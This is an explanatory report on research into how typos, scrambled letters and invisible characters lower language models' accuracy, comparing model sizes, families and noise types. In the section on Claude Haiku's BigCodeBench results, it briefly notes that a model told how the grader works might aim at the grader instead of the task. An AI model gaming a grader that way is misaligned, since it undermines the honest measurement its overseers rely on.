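The error ratio is less favourable to larger models. It does not fall steadily with size among the Qwen models. Splitting words into characters multiplied the wrong answers of the 8-billion-parameter and 70-billion-parameter Llama models by the same factor, though the larger model had fewer wrong answers to begin with.

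Parameter count predicts a model's loss much better within a family than across families. For example, the 4-billion-parameter Qwen lost a slightly smaller share of its score than the 70-billion-parameter Llama.

Size is harder to define for some models. Zhuo and colleagues also tested Qwen3-30B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model with about 30 billion parameters that uses only about 3 billion of them for any one token. Its score fell from 94.1% to 91.4%, a relative loss of 2.9%. That loss is between those of the 14-billion and 32-billion models and well below that of the 4-billion one, so in this case the total number of parameters was a better guide to the loss than the number in use.

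In their main experiment, Zhuo and colleagues inserted invisible characters after every visible one, a method meant to stop candidates in online exams from pasting questions into a chatbot. With one invisible character after each letter, "the" becomes six tokens. Larger models did better within each family, although the Llama models all did very poorly. The method can defeat even fairly large models. With reasoning mode on, the mixture-of-experts Qwen scored 95.6% on clean problems, 57.5% with one invisible character after each visible one, and 2.2% with three. Nobody types like this by accident, so these figures show a limit of the models rather than their everyday behaviour.

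### Llama 3 and Mistral under heavy noise, 2024

An earlier study, *Tokenization Falling Short* (Chai, Fang and colleagues, 2024), found that larger size did not protect models from a drop in performance. It compared Llama 3 8B with Llama 3 70B, and Mistral 7B with Mixtral 8x7B, a mixture-of-experts model that uses 13 billion parameters at a time. It also included OpenAI's GPT-4 Turbo in the two tests that could be run on it.

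They damaged the questions in four benchmarks and left the answers intact. The benchmarks were MMLU, with 14,042 multiple-choice exam questions; TruthfulQA, with 817 questions that invite common misconceptions; GSM8K, with 1,319 maths problems; and HumanEval, with 164 programming tasks. On HumanEval, they damaged only the written description of each task.

Chai and colleagues used four kinds of damage, each applied to groups of two, three or five neighbouring units:

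- shuffling the characters of a group within a word, with a probability of 50%
- inserting, deleting or replacing a character, with a probability of 10% for each edit
- shuffling whole tokens, with a probability of 50%
- inserting, deleting or replacing whole tokens, with a total probability of 30%

Chai and colleagues found that every model lost accuracy under character edits, "regardless of the parameter sizes". Adding, removing or replacing text did more harm than shuffling it. GPT-4 Turbo stayed accurate when the researchers shuffled characters, whatever the size of the group.

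The statement about parameter sizes means only that both small and large models lost accuracy, not that they lost the same amount. Chai and colleagues published the accuracies under noise only as graphs, which makes it hard to compare the relative losses of the two Llama models. They conclude that more parameters reduce the problem without removing it, and Zhao and colleagues reached a similar conclusion two years later.

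The noise was also much heavier than in ordinary typing. If each group receives at most one edit, as the paper's example suggests, then about 15% of characters are edited with groups of two characters, and about 6% with groups of five. By the formula for converting character errors into word errors, these rates damage roughly 56% and 27% of five-letter words. Even the lighter setting has more than twice the error rate that people leave uncorrected on phones.

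Chai and colleagues also found that most models did as well or better when the groups were larger. They suggested that longer groups preserve more of the context, but a simpler explanation may be that larger groups mean fewer edits.

Some of the accuracy loss was unavoidable for any model. MulTypo protects numbers, but Chai and colleagues' edits could change any character, including digits. In their printed example, the expected output "5" becomes "H5". A reader might guess that the "H" is a mistake, but if an edit turns a 5 into an 8 in a maths problem, the original number usually can't be recovered. Large and small models will both get that problem wrong, so this noise makes their losses look more alike than ordinary typos would.

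### Stability when the prompt changes but the spelling does not

The strongest recent evidence against a link between size and stability comes from Karmakar and Chatterjee (2026), in *What Single-Prompt Accuracy Misses*. They tested ten instruction-tuned models with 1.0 to 7.6 billion parameters on 500 examples from each of five English benchmarks. They asked every question in five ways, by paraphrasing the instruction, moving it, adding three solved examples, dropping the explicit instruction, and asking for a different output format. None of these changes involved typos.

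Karmakar and Chatterjee measured stability as the gap between a model's best and worst accuracy across the prompts, excluding the change of format. They then calculated the Spearman correlation between this gap and the number of parameters. This correlation compares the order of two lists and runs from −1 to +1. A negative value here would mean that larger models are more stable.

The table gives the correlation for all ten models, followed by the gap, in points of accuracy, for the three families with two sizes.

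| Benchmark | Correlation of size and gap | Llama 3.2, 1B → 3B | Gemma 3, 1B → 4B | Qwen 2.5, 3B → 7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST-2 (sentiment of film reviews) | +0.26 | 20.2 → 27.0 | 29.6 → 45.6 | 2.8 → 9.6 |
| MNLI (logical inference) | +0.47 | 11.0 → 11.0 | 16.0 → 25.4 | 40.2 → 21.8 |
| AG News (topics of news stories) | −0.24 | 41.4 → 53.6 | 46.4 → 49.4 | 61.0 → 23.6 |
| ARC-Challenge (school science) | +0.02 | 9.8 → 9.8 | 17.6 → 37.0 | 5.4 → 4.8 |
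| MMLU-Pro (hard exam questions) | +0.30 | 3.6 → 6.4 | 14.4 → 15.6 | 8.4 → 18.8 |

Four of the five correlations are positive, but none is close to statistically significant (on SST-2, for example, p = 0.47). Within families, the larger model had a wider gap in ten of the 15 comparisons, a narrower gap in three, and the same gap in two.

With only ten models, however, a correlation would have to reach about 0.65 in either direction to be significant at the 5% level, so the test could detect only a strong relationship. One outlier, a 7-billion-parameter Qwen trained to imitate the reasoning of DeepSeek-R1, had a gap of 91.6 points on SST-2. Without it, the correlation on that benchmark drops from 0.26 to about 0.12.

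Like absolute loss, the gap favours weak models, and the five main models in the study got only 16% to 29% of the answers right on MMLU-Pro.

Two Gemma models appear in both this audit and the MulTypo tests. In MulTypo, typos lowered the 4-billion-parameter model's score by 5.7% and the 1-billion-parameter model's by 9.9%. In the audit, however, changes to the prompt changed the larger model's accuracy more on all five benchmarks. Tolerating typos and tolerating a reworded prompt may therefore be separate abilities. The audit is a reason not to assume that larger models are steadier in general, but it provides no direct evidence about spelling.

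The way researchers mark answers could distort the results of typo tests. When Karmakar and Chatterjee asked models to reason step by step on ARC-Challenge but marked only the first character of each reply, average accuracy across the five main models fell from 79.6% to 14.2%. When they searched the same replies for the final answer, accuracy was 75.5%. The models had usually chosen the right option, but their replies started with words such as "Let" or "First".

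Zhao and colleagues limited replies to 5 tokens on XNLI and MMMLU and to 200 on the maths problems. If typos make a model comment on the spelling or restate the question first, it may reach the limit before answering and be marked wrong even if it understood the question.

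## Do the strongest chat models still lose accuracy to typos?

The strongest chat models still lose accuracy to typos, but how much depends on the test. *Brittlebench* (Romanou, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2026) found that typos lowered the MMLU accuracy of Claude Opus 4.5, a top-tier Anthropic model, by roughly 2%. *Lexical Perturbations Disrupt LLM Reasoning* (Zhu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.4 on a mix of reading, common-sense and maths questions with a typo in one word in ten, and its accuracy fell by 5 to 15 points. Some of that larger loss probably came from typos in numbers, which no model can undo.

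OpenAI, Anthropic and Google do not publish parameter counts for their leading chat models, so "larger" has to mean a higher price tier, such as Claude Opus over Claude Haiku, or a later generation, such as GPT-4 after GPT-3.5. Neither measures size reliably, because a later model may have fewer parameters than the one it replaces but better training. Tests of these models can show whether better models tolerate typos better, but not whether parameter count is the reason.

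### GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 on scrambled text, 2023

The clearest jump between two generations came with GPT-4. In *Unnatural Error Correction*, Cao, Kojima and colleagues (2023) scrambled the letters inside words but left numbers written in digits unchanged. They tested whether models could write out the original sentence and answer multiple-choice questions about a scrambled passage.

They scored the first task by edit distance, the number of single-character edits that separate two texts. Let *D*ₛ be the distance from the original to the scrambled text and *D*ᵣ the distance from the original to the model's reconstruction. The recovery rate is the share of the distance that the model removes:

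recovery rate = (*D*ₛ − *D*ᵣ) / *D*ₛ

A perfect reconstruction scores 100%, and a model that returns the scrambled text unchanged scores 0%. A model that makes matters worse scores below zero. (The formula printed in the paper has the numerator the other way round, but the reported figures follow this definition.)

Cao and colleagues tested whether models could restore scrambled text, using 418 passages from 2023 news stories that the models were unlikely to have memorised. With every letter scrambled, the passages were about 135 edits away from the originals on average. GPT-4 reduced this to 5.5 edits, a recovery rate of 95.9%, and GPT-3.5 reduced it to 29.8, a rate of 77.9%. The open models Llama 2 70B and Falcon 180B had negative recovery rates, meaning their output was further from the originals than the scrambled text was. The gaps narrowed when the first and last letters of each word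 stayed in place. GPT-4 then recovered 96.7%, GPT-3.5 90.8%, Falcon 82.7% and Llama 71.3%.

The second task needs a different correction, because a model can answer some questions without reading the passage at all. Cao and colleagues measured this directly by replacing the letters of the passage with random ones. With *A* for accuracy, their relative performance gain is

relative performance gain = (*A*scrambled − *A*random) / (*A*clean − *A*random)

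This equals one minus the chance-corrected loss, but with a measured floor instead of the guessing rate. The table gives accuracy on DREAM, a set of three-choice questions about everyday dialogues. The last column is for dialogues with every letter scrambled.

| Model | Parameters (billions) | Clean | First and last letters kept | Every letter scrambled | Random letters | Relative performance gain |
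|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | not published | 96.7% | 96.4% | 87.4% | 46.5% | 81.5% |
| GPT-3.5 | not published | 92.5% | 83.9% | 45.6% | 26.1% | 29.4% |
| Llama 2 | 70 | 93.3% | 84.4% | 54.3% | 47.9% | 14.2% |
| Falcon | 180 | 93.7% | 84.5% | 55.4% | 51.2% | 9.9% |

The four models scored within about four points of each other on clean dialogues. With every letter scrambled, GPT-4 lost 9.3 points and GPT-3.5 lost 46.9. Falcon, which has 180 billion parameters, lost 38.3 points and scored only about four points higher than it did on random letters. Cao and colleagues ran Falcon in a compressed form, which may have lowered its scores, but the result still suggests that a large parameter count was not enough to make a model tolerate scrambling.

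GPT-3.5 lost more points than Falcon and scored lower on the scrambled dialogues, yet its relative performance gain is three times as high. The difference comes from its score on random letters, which was only 26.1%. That is below the 33% expected from guessing, perhaps because GPT-3.5 often declined to choose when it could not read the dialogue. A lower score on random letters raises the relative gain for the same score on scrambled dialogues.

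Accidental typos don't scramble every word. When Cao and colleagues scrambled 20% of the words, GPT-4 lost 0.4 points, or about four questions, and GPT-3.5 lost 5.2. The gap was similar in maths, where scrambling every word of the question in multiple-choice word problems lowered GPT-4's accuracy from 66.9% to 64.2% and GPT-3.5's from 52.8% to 29.9%.

Ordinary typos reduced GPT-3.5's accuracy much less than scrambling did. *Noisy Exemplars Make Large Language Models More Robust* (2023) reports that typos lowered accuracy on the GSM8K maths problems by 3.4 to 4.4 points, compared with 9.7 to 12.2 points for replacing words with synonyms.

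### Cheap and expensive models of one generation, 2024

*Mind Scramble* (Yu, Mao and colleagues, 2024) tested GPT-4o, its cheaper version GPT-4o-mini, the older GPT-3.5 and several open models on GSM8K and other benchmarks. Some of the changes it made to the text were close to typos, such as dropping the first letter or adding an extra one, but it applied them to every word. The table gives accuracy on GSM8K.

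| Model | Clean | Extra letter at the start of each word | First letter of each word missing | Inner letters reordered | All letters reordered |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 77.0% | 70.8% | 69.0% | 64.0% | 32.8% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 90.3% | 87.5% | 82.3% | 79.2% | 45.0% |
| GPT-4o | 91.8% | 90.3% | 90.8% | 89.8% | 82.7% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 97.0% | 94.8% | 91.8% | 88.0% | 51.3% |

GPT-4o-mini and GPT-4o were 1.5 points apart on clean problems, 8.5 points apart when the first letter of each word was missing, and 37.7 points apart when all the letters were out of order. Noise tolerance depended more on price tier than on generation here. GPT-4o-mini is newer than GPT-3.5 and scored 13 points higher on clean problems, but both lost 8.0 points to missing first letters and about 45 points to full reordering.

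A high score on clean text does not guarantee tolerance of noise. Llama 3.1 70B had the highest clean score of the four models in the table but finished more than 30 points behind GPT-4o when all the letters were out of order. The differences were small for single insertions and deletions, and GPT-4o lost no more than 2 points even with an error in every word.

Singh, Singh and Vatsal (2024), in *Robustness of Large Language Models to Perturbations in Text*, also found that text-generating models coped well with noise in general, unlike BERT and RoBERTa, when they added varying levels of it to several datasets. They added results from GPT-4 and Llama 3 in an October 2025 revision.

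They also used benchmarks with the kinds of errors people really make. With little prompting, the models set a new record in grammatical error correction, where a model rewrites a sentence without its mistakes. This is good evidence that chat models recognise ordinary errors, but they may still lose accuracy on harder tasks. A model that tolerates typos far better than BERT can still lose several points, and a model that can correct a sentence when asked may not do so reliably while solving a problem.

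### Why typos seemed to improve Claude Haiku

In one experiment, typos seemed to improve a model's accuracy. In *Adding Typos Made Haiku’s Accuracy Go Up*, a team tested several Claude models, with extended reasoning switched off, on a version of the programming benchmark BigCodeBench with typos added. At a typo rate of 16%, accuracy had dropped by 9% for Opus, the expensive model, and risen by 22% for Haiku, the cheap one. The team did not specify whether these figures are percentage points or percentages of the original score.

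Their typo rate appears to count characters rather than words. In their 24-word sample, 3 words contain typos at a 4% rate and 12 do at 16%. They put the human typo rate at about 3% and found that most models held steady up to that level. Their 3% is a little above the 2.34% of characters that people left wrong in the phone study by Palin and colleagues.

The team checked three explanations for Haiku's gain:

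1. They first suspected that hard-to-read text makes the model try harder, as some research on difficult fonts suggests for students. But Haiku's answers became shorter as typos increased, as did those of Opus.
2. They then tested whether all small models behave this way. Haiku 3.5 and Haiku 4.5 both improved, but small models from the Gemini, GPT, Qwen and Llama families did not.
3. Finally, they tried two other benchmarks on which Haiku had room to improve, BIG-Bench Hard and GPQA Diamond. Typos lowered its scores on both.

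The effect was therefore specific to Haiku on BigCodeBench, and the logs show why. Haiku and Opus often wrote several blocks of code in one answer, but the grading program read only the last block. If a model put a working program first and, for example, a short usage example last, the grader would test the usage example and mark the answer wrong. As typos increased, Haiku switched from several blocks to a single one in about 20% of cases, which let the grader find the program.

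When the team graded every block, Haiku's accuracy no longer rose with typos. Changing only the grader raised Haiku's score from 31% to 53%, so the original grader had missed many correct answers at every noise level. Opus also wrote several blocks, and its 9% loss appears to have been measured with the original grader, so the true loss could be larger or smaller.

The team built their own grader because the existing ones did not suit prompts with typos. Those graders also pick a single block. BigCodeBench's official code takes the longest valid one, and a widely used alternative takes the first. With any of these rules, a change in an answer's format can look like a change in ability. Telling the model how the grader works would avoid the problem, but the team point out that it could also encourage a model to aim at the grader instead of the task.

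### GPT-5, GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.5

Zhu and colleagues tested newer models at a more ordinary noise rate. They made one typo in each of 10% of the words. In one condition they replaced a letter with its neighbour on the keyboard, and in another they swapped two adjacent letters. The table shows average scores over four benchmarks: yes/no questions about a passage, everyday physical reasoning, choosing the best continuation of a text, and GSM8K. They ran GPT-5.4 twice, once with reasoning off and once with reasoning set to high.

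| Model | Clean | Wrong keys | Swapped letters | Loss to wrong keys (points) | Relative loss to wrong keys | Error ratio for wrong keys | Loss to swaps (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 87.8% | 79.8% | 81.8% | 8.0 | 9.1% | 1.7 | 6.0 |
| GPT-5.4, reasoning off | 90.8% | 81.5% | 85.8% | 9.3 | 10.2% | 2.0 | 5.0 |
| GPT-5.4, high reasoning | 90.5% | 75.8% | 81.8% | 14.7 | 16.2% | 2.5 | 8.7 |
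| Qwen3.5 9B | 86.9% | 73.2% | 70.2% | 13.7 | 15.8% | 2.0 | 16.7 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 80.4% | 68.0% | 63.2% | 12.4 | 15.4% | 1.6 | 17.2 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 69.6% | 55.0% | 53.9% | 14.6 | 21.0% | 1.5 | 15.7 |
| Mistral 7B | 58.8% | 47.6% | 45.9% | 11.2 | 19.0% | 1.3 | 12.9 |

With reasoning off, the OpenAI models lost fewer points than all four small open models. But GPT-5.4 lost about as much as the older GPT-4o, and led it by less than two points under wrong-key typos. High reasoning effort increased the loss but hardly changed the score on clean text.

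Zhu and colleagues tested the closed models on only 100 examples per benchmark, 400 in all, so each score has a margin of error of about four points. That is too wide to distinguish GPT-4o from GPT-5.4 with reasoning off. The 5.7-point gap between GPT-5.4's two reasoning settings with wrong-key typos amounts to about 23 questions, so it needs confirming in a larger test.

Typos in numbers are a bigger problem. Zhu and colleagues' edits could change digits, as could Chai and colleagues', but MulTypo's could not. In Zhu and colleagues' tests of open models on GSM8K, a swap that hit a number turned a correct answer into a wrong one 77% of the time, compared with 33% for other swaps.

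Two tests of GPT-4o gave very different results, probably because they affected numbers differently. In Zhu and colleagues' test, swapping characters in 10% of the words lowered its GSM8K score from 90% to 70% when it reasoned step by step. In Yu and colleagues' test, reordering the inner letters of every word lowered its score by only 2 points. Reordering inner characters cannot change a number of up to three digits, but a single swap can turn 14 into 41.

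Romanou and colleagues were more careful to preserve the meaning of each question. They had a language model judge samples of the altered questions, and three experts labelled samples with typos and other risky changes. In 99.8% of the judged cases, the question kept all its crucial information. This may be one reason typos lowered Opus 4.5's accuracy so little on MMLU, though MMLU also contains less arithmetic than GSM8K.

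Their wider comparison groups typos with other word changes, such as merging two words, splitting one, or deleting common words like "the". For each benchmark, they took whichever change lowered a model's score most, then averaged these losses over six multiple-choice benchmarks. Opus 4.5 lost 6.5 points and GPT-5 lost 9.3, while the open models, with 4 to 70 billion parameters, lost between 7.1 and 9.4. Because these are worst-case figures, the average loss from typos alone can be no larger.

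Romanou and colleagues conclude that scale alone does not solve the problem, but the open models in their results show a modest benefit from size. The loss fell from 9.3 points for the 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 to 7.5 for the 32-billion one, and from 9.4 for the 8-billion Llama 3.1 to 7.1 for the 70-billion one. They ran GPT-5 with minimal reasoning, so its large loss is not its best possible result.

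Asking Opus 4.5 to reason step by step helped only slightly, reducing the average loss across typos, deleted common words and extra spaces from 2.79 points to 2.38. In Zhu and colleagues' test of GPT-5.4, by contrast, reasoning did harm.

Neither of these 2026 studies compares a cheap and an expensive closed model of the same generation. The Claude experiment does, but its initial grader makes the comparison unreliable. A sound test would give both models the same questions, with human-like typos in about 10% of words but none in numbers, and would include enough questions to detect a difference of one or two points.

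### How an easy test hides a loss

A model that answers nearly every clean question correctly may seem to tolerate typos partly because it can answer some questions without the damaged text. On the news questions used by Cao and colleagues, GPT-4 scored 97.7% with clean passages and still scored 62.1% when random letters replaced the passage, so it could answer many of them from the question, the options and its prior knowledge. Scrambling every letter lowered its score by only 4.3 points, to 93.4%, but that was 12% of the 35.6 points that depended on reading the passage.

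The same pattern is stronger on BoolQ, a benchmark of yes/no questions, where Yu and colleagues found that GPT-4o scored 91.3% whether the letters were in order or completely scrambled. This doesn't mean GPT-4o read the scrambled text perfectly, because the same scrambling lowered its score by 9 points on GSM8K, where every detail of the problem matters.

If a model's accuracy on clean text is high, a small drop in accuracy can also be a large relative increase in errors. When Cao and colleagues scrambled half the words in the DREAM dialogues, GPT-4's accuracy fell 2.3 points, from 96.7% to 94.4%, but its wrong answers rose from about 34 to 57 in roughly a thousand questions, an error ratio of 1.7.

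Averages can also hide a weakness in one kind of question. DREAM includes a small group of arithmetic questions, apparently 46 of them. With every letter scrambled but the digits intact, GPT-4's accuracy on these fell from 76.1% to 45.7%, while its accuracy on the whole set fell from 96.7% to 87.4%. The group is small, but a drop from 35 correct answers to 21 is hard to attribute to chance.

Nearly solved benchmarks are still useful if researchers look at individual questions instead of the average. Romanou and colleagues recorded whether each model answered each question correctly in every altered version. If a model gets a question right in some versions and wrong in others, it is sensitive to the wording, whereas always getting it right or always getting it wrong reflects how hard the question is for that model.

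Romanou and colleagues found that sensitivity to changes in the text accounted for more than half of the variation on MMLU and GPQA across the models they tested. They suggest that many models have reached similar levels of knowledge on these tests, so much of the remaining difference between them now comes from how well they tolerate surface changes. For the commercial models, sensitivity made up more than a quarter of the total variation across the benchmarks. These figures cover all the changes tested, including padding and paraphrases, so they do not isolate the effect of typos.

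### Typos in medical and legal questions

*Perceive and Calibrate* (2025) describes a way to add noise to questions for medical models that read both images and text. It inserts, deletes, swaps and replaces characters at random positions, and separately adds unrelated sentences, because clinicians often include background that the question doesn't need. Because the typos are random, a test using this method would probably overstate the harm from ordinary typing errors.

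*From Fuzzy Speech to Medical Insight* (2025), which presents a benchmark of patients' descriptions of their symptoms, says language models handle typos better than earlier systems. Its example is PhenoBCBERT, which still identified the right medical concept after random letters in the relevant words were changed. PhenoBCBERT is based on BERT, so the example offers little evidence about current chat models. Patients' descriptions are also vague and sometimes inconsistent, so a low score on the benchmark would not by itself show that spelling was the cause.

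*Legal Reasoning Is Not Lawyering* (2026) argues for measuring the effect of typos on questions from people who represent themselves in court. Existing legal benchmarks mostly assume that a lawyer has already organised the question. The paper predicts a substantial gap in accuracy between the two kinds of input, citing general studies in which typos and grammatical errors lowered scores by roughly 20% to 33%. Those figures date from 2023, and the results for GPT-4o and Claude Opus 4.5 suggest that they are too high for simple typos in current models. But a wrong date or sum of money in a legal question could lower accuracy as much as a wrong number in a maths problem, and a benchmark that keeps typos out of numbers would miss this.

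## Which kinds of noise still cause failures in large models?

Large models still fail when noise removes or replaces letters in many words, changes a number, or corrupts the few words a question depends on. They do much better when every letter is present but out of order. They also make mistakes about the letters themselves, such as miscounting the Rs in a misspelled word.

### Typos and scrambled letters

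*Understanding the Ability of LLMs to Handle Character-Level Perturbation* (Zhuo et al., ICML 2026) provides the widest comparison of noise types across model sizes. It extends the team's study of invisible characters by adding typos and scrambling. Zhuo and colleagues damaged 30%, 50%, 70% or 100% of the words in GSM8K maths problems, then gave the problems to Qwen3 models with 0.6 to 235 billion parameters, two Llama models with 70 billion, and DeepSeek-V3.1 with 671 billion.

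The scrambling condition shuffled the characters inside each chosen word, and the typo condition made four successive edits to each chosen word. People hardly ever type this badly. If words have five letters, four edits in 30% of the words come to about 24 edits per 100 characters, ten times the 2.34% of characters that people leave wrong on phones. Some edits were also unlike real typing slips, because an "a" could become a lookalike such as "4" or "@" as well as a neighbouring letter such as "s". A typo could therefore put a new digit into a maths problem.

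The table gives accuracy with reasoning mode off. For mixture-of-experts models, the number in brackets is how many parameters the model uses per token.

| Model | Parameters (billions) | Clean | Typos, 30% of words | Typos, all words | Scrambled, 30% of words | Scrambled, all words |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 | 0.6 | 59.0% | 17.2% | 0.6% | 26.5% | 0.8% |
| | 1.7 | 77.4% | 30.1% | 1.7% | 44.8% | 3.1% |
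| | 4 | 90.9% | 33.1% | 1.5% | 57.5% | 7.1% |
| | 8 | 93.2% | 45.9% | 2.0% | 67.0% | 14.0% |
| | 14 | 94.7% | 54.0% | 0.8% | 75.8% | 26.7% |
| | 32 | 95.8% | 62.0% | 5.5% | 83.0% | 62.2% |
| | 30 (3) | 94.1% | 48.2% | 1.1% | 71.6% | 40.7% |
| | 235 (22) | 94.8% | 50.3% | 3.3% | 85.7% | 71.6% |
| Llama 3.1 | 70 | 93.6% | 62.5% | 6.9% | 79.8% | 35.8% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 671 (37) | 96.3% | 69.0% | 11.9% | 87.5% | 82.6% |

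The clean score of the 1.7-billion-parameter Qwen is 77.4% here but was 85.3% in the same researchers' test with one token per character, so its losses are less certain than those of the other models.

Qwen3-30B-A3B, which uses about 3 billion parameters at a time, handled scrambled words much better than typos when every word was altered. It solved 40.7% of the problems with every word scrambled and 1.1% with a typo in every word. It solved 94.1% of the clean problems and 48.2% with typos in 30% of the words.

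Zhuo and colleagues attribute the difference to what each kind of noise preserves. Scrambling keeps all the letters of a word. The letters of "plate" can spell only a handful of words, such as "petal" or "pleat", and the rest of the sentence usually shows which one is meant. Four edits to a five-letter word may leave only one or two of the original letters, so even a perfect reader would have to guess. The scrambling probably left most numbers intact, because DeepSeek-V3.1 could hardly have solved 82.6% of the problems otherwise.

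Invisible characters were the most damaging noise for many models. With two of them after every visible character, only DeepSeek-V3.1 and the 235-billion-parameter Qwen scored above 7%. The harm grew with the length of the text.

### Where size helps and where it stops helping

With typos in 30% of the words, accuracy rose with each increase in size across the six ordinary Qwen models, from 17.2% at 0.6 billion parameters to 62.0% at 32 billion. The share of accuracy lost to typos fell from 71% for the smallest model to 35% for the largest, though it rose slightly between 1.7 and 4 billion parameters.

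The other two measures, points lost and error ratio, give less consistent results. The 4-billion-parameter model lost the most points, 57.8, compared with 41.8 for the smallest model and 33.8 for the largest. Medium-sized models also lost the most points in the MulTypo tests, which used much less noise. The error ratio rises with size, from 2.0 for the smallest model to 9.0 for the largest, because the largest model, with 32 billion parameters, makes so few mistakes on clean problems.

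When every word contained typos, model size made almost no difference, since more parameters cannot restore letters missing from the text. No Qwen model solved more than 5.5% of the problems, and DeepSeek-V3.1 solved 11.9%.

Scrambling every word, by contrast, widened the gap between models. The 14-billion-parameter Qwen solved 26.7% of the problems and the 32-billion one solved 62.2%, although they were about one point apart on clean problems. Yu and colleagues also found a wide gap between GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini on fully scrambled problems. Heavy scrambling may therefore separate large models from small ones better than any other noise in these tests. But it is a poor guide to how models handle everyday typing, in which scrambled words are rare.

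Size is harder to compare for mixture-of-experts models, which use only some of their parameters at a time. With typos in 30% of the words, Qwen3-235B-A22B scored only 2.1 points more than Qwen3-30B-A3B, although it has nearly eight times as many parameters. That gap is within the margin of error, which is almost three points for scores near 50% on 1,319 problems. Both models also scored well below the ordinary 32-billion-parameter Qwen. With every word scrambled, however, the 235-billion-parameter model led the 30-billion one by 31 points and the 32-billion one by 9. In the earlier test with one token per character, the total number of parameters predicted the loss better than the number in use, but here neither predicts the results for both kinds of noise. Part of the difference may come from the setup, because Zhuo and colleagues ran the largest Qwen and DeepSeek-V3.1 through the developers'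 own services, with the default limits on answer length, and ran the others themselves.

Model families also differ in which types of noise they tolerate. Llama 3.1 70B and the 32-billion-parameter Qwen scored about the same with typos in 30% of the words, at 62.5% and 62.0%. With every word scrambled, Llama dropped to 35.8%, while Qwen still scored 62.2%.

### Missing letters do more harm than extra ones

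Zhuo and colleagues also applied one kind of edit at a time. Deleting letters hurt accuracy most and inserting them hurt least, although the comparison appears only as a graph. An insertion keeps all the original letters in order. A replacement loses a letter but keeps the word's length, while a deletion loses a letter and leaves no sign of where it was.

Yu and colleagues found a similar pattern, with GPT-4o-mini's performance dropping more from missing first letters than from extra ones. Neither edit hurt GPT-4o much, so the type of edit matters less for a stronger model.

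Missing letters do more harm than extra letters, and they are also more common. In the phone study by Palin and colleagues, people left three times as many missing letters as extra ones in their text. A test that uses all types of edits equally often therefore contains a larger share of mild errors than phone users' text does.

### Human-like typos do less harm than random ones

MulTypo's typos are based on the keyboard layout. To test whether this makes them easier for a model to handle, Zhao and colleagues gave Gemma 3 4B questions in English, German, French and Hindi with three kinds of noise: MulTypo's human-like typos, the same four types of edit made without regard to the keyboard, and real mistakes from the Wikipedia list that Aliakbarzadeh and colleagues had compiled.

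| Task | Noise rate | Random typos | Wikipedia mistakes | Human-like typos |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logical inference (XNLI) | 10% | 56.3 | 57.7 | 55.8 |
| | 40% | 48.8 | 50.2 | 49.3 |
| | 70% | 40.7 | 38.8 | 43.2 |
| Questions about a passage (Belebele) | 10% | 74.8 | 73.1 | 76.6 |
| | 40% | 63.2 | 63.6 | 64.9 |
| | 70% | 56.2 | 52.7 | 61.9 |
| Exam questions (MMMLU) | 10% | 35.7 | 37.8 | 43.4 |
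| | 40% | 33.2 | 33.9 | 37.5 |
| | 70% | 30.6 | 30.5 | 31.3 |
| Maths problems (MGSM) | 10% | 46.9 | 53.3 | 53.8 |
| | 40% | 26.0 | 36.2 | 42.7 |
| | 70% | 12.0 | 16.4 | 38.8 |

The kind of typo matters most in maths. With 40% noise, the model solved 42.7% of the problems with human-like typos and 26.0% with random ones. At 70% noise, it solved more than three times as many with human-like typos as with random ones. The test has 250 problems in each of the four languages, so the margin of error is about three points, far smaller than these gaps. In logical inference, the differences are small and neither kind of typo is consistently harder.

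Of the three kinds of noise that Zhao and colleagues compare, MulTypo's human-like typos left the highest score in 12 of 15 comparisons, though these include a translation task where the differences were small. The paper nevertheless describes the harm from MulTypo as generally between that of the other two.

In a repeat of the comparison with Qwen3 4B on all five tasks, random typos did significantly more harm than human-like typos at every noise rate in maths and in questions about a passage. In translation, the difference was significant only at a 70% noise rate, and in inference and exam questions it was not significant at any rate.

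They suggest that random typos probably do more harm because the models' training text contains human typos but few random ones. In maths, there may be a second reason. MulTypo never changes numbers, but it is unclear from the description of the random typos whether they also left numbers unchanged. If they didn't, some of them changed the problem itself.

The comparison with Wikipedia mistakes has a similar weakness. Some mistakes on that list replace one real word with another that has a different meaning, so some of the harm comes from changed content, not from spelling.

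Tests with random typos can overstate the harm from ordinary typing errors, so results such as those of Chai and colleagues, who made edits without regard to keyboard layout, are best read as an upper limit on that harm.

### Which tasks lose most

Zhao and colleagues conclude that typos hurt multi-step reasoning much more than classification. They point to Qwen's steady scores on logical inference and to OLMo, which lost less than 10 points on inference at 70% noise even though it learned mostly from English text. The three families' maths scores fell much further. The instruction-tuned Gemma models, for example, dropped from about 48 on clean problems to about 33 at 40% noise.

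Guessing explains part of this contrast. Gemma 3 4B scored 55.8 on inference with 10% human-like typos and 43.2 with 70%, a drop of 12.6 points. Random guessing would score 33.3, so the model lost 56% of its margin above chance. In maths, where a lucky guess is very unlikely, its score fell 28% between the same two noise rates, from 53.8 to 38.8. By this measure, heavier noise did more damage to inference than to maths. Inference looks most robust at low noise rates and when the drop is measured in points.

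Guessing has a similar effect in the tests by Zhu and colleagues, which put typos in 10% of the words. The table shows averages across their four small open models, with the loss corrected for guessing in the last two columns.

| Benchmark | Guessing | Clean | Wrong keys | Swapped letters | Corrected loss, wrong keys | Corrected loss, swaps |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BoolQ (yes/no questions about a passage) | 50% | 85.9% | 76.7% | 78.7% | 26% | 20% |
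| PIQA (everyday physical reasoning, two options) | 50% | 79.7% | 63.3% | 63.4% | 55% | 55% |
| HellaSwag (best continuation of a text, four options) | 25% | 61.6% | 48.0% | 46.7% | 37% | 41% |
| GSM8K (maths problems) | 0% | 68.6% | 55.7% | 44.4% | 19% | 35% |

Zhu and colleagues call multi-step reasoning the most vulnerable. Scores on GSM8K, a set of multi-step math problems, fell the most when letters were swapped, by 24.2 points on average, but they fell less than scores on PIQA or HellaSwag when letters were replaced by wrong keys. Either kind of typo alone removed more than half of PIQA's score above guessing. PIQA's two options often differ in only a word or two, so one typo in the right place can remove the only clue. BoolQ asks about a whole passage, which often contains the needed fact more than once or in words without typos.

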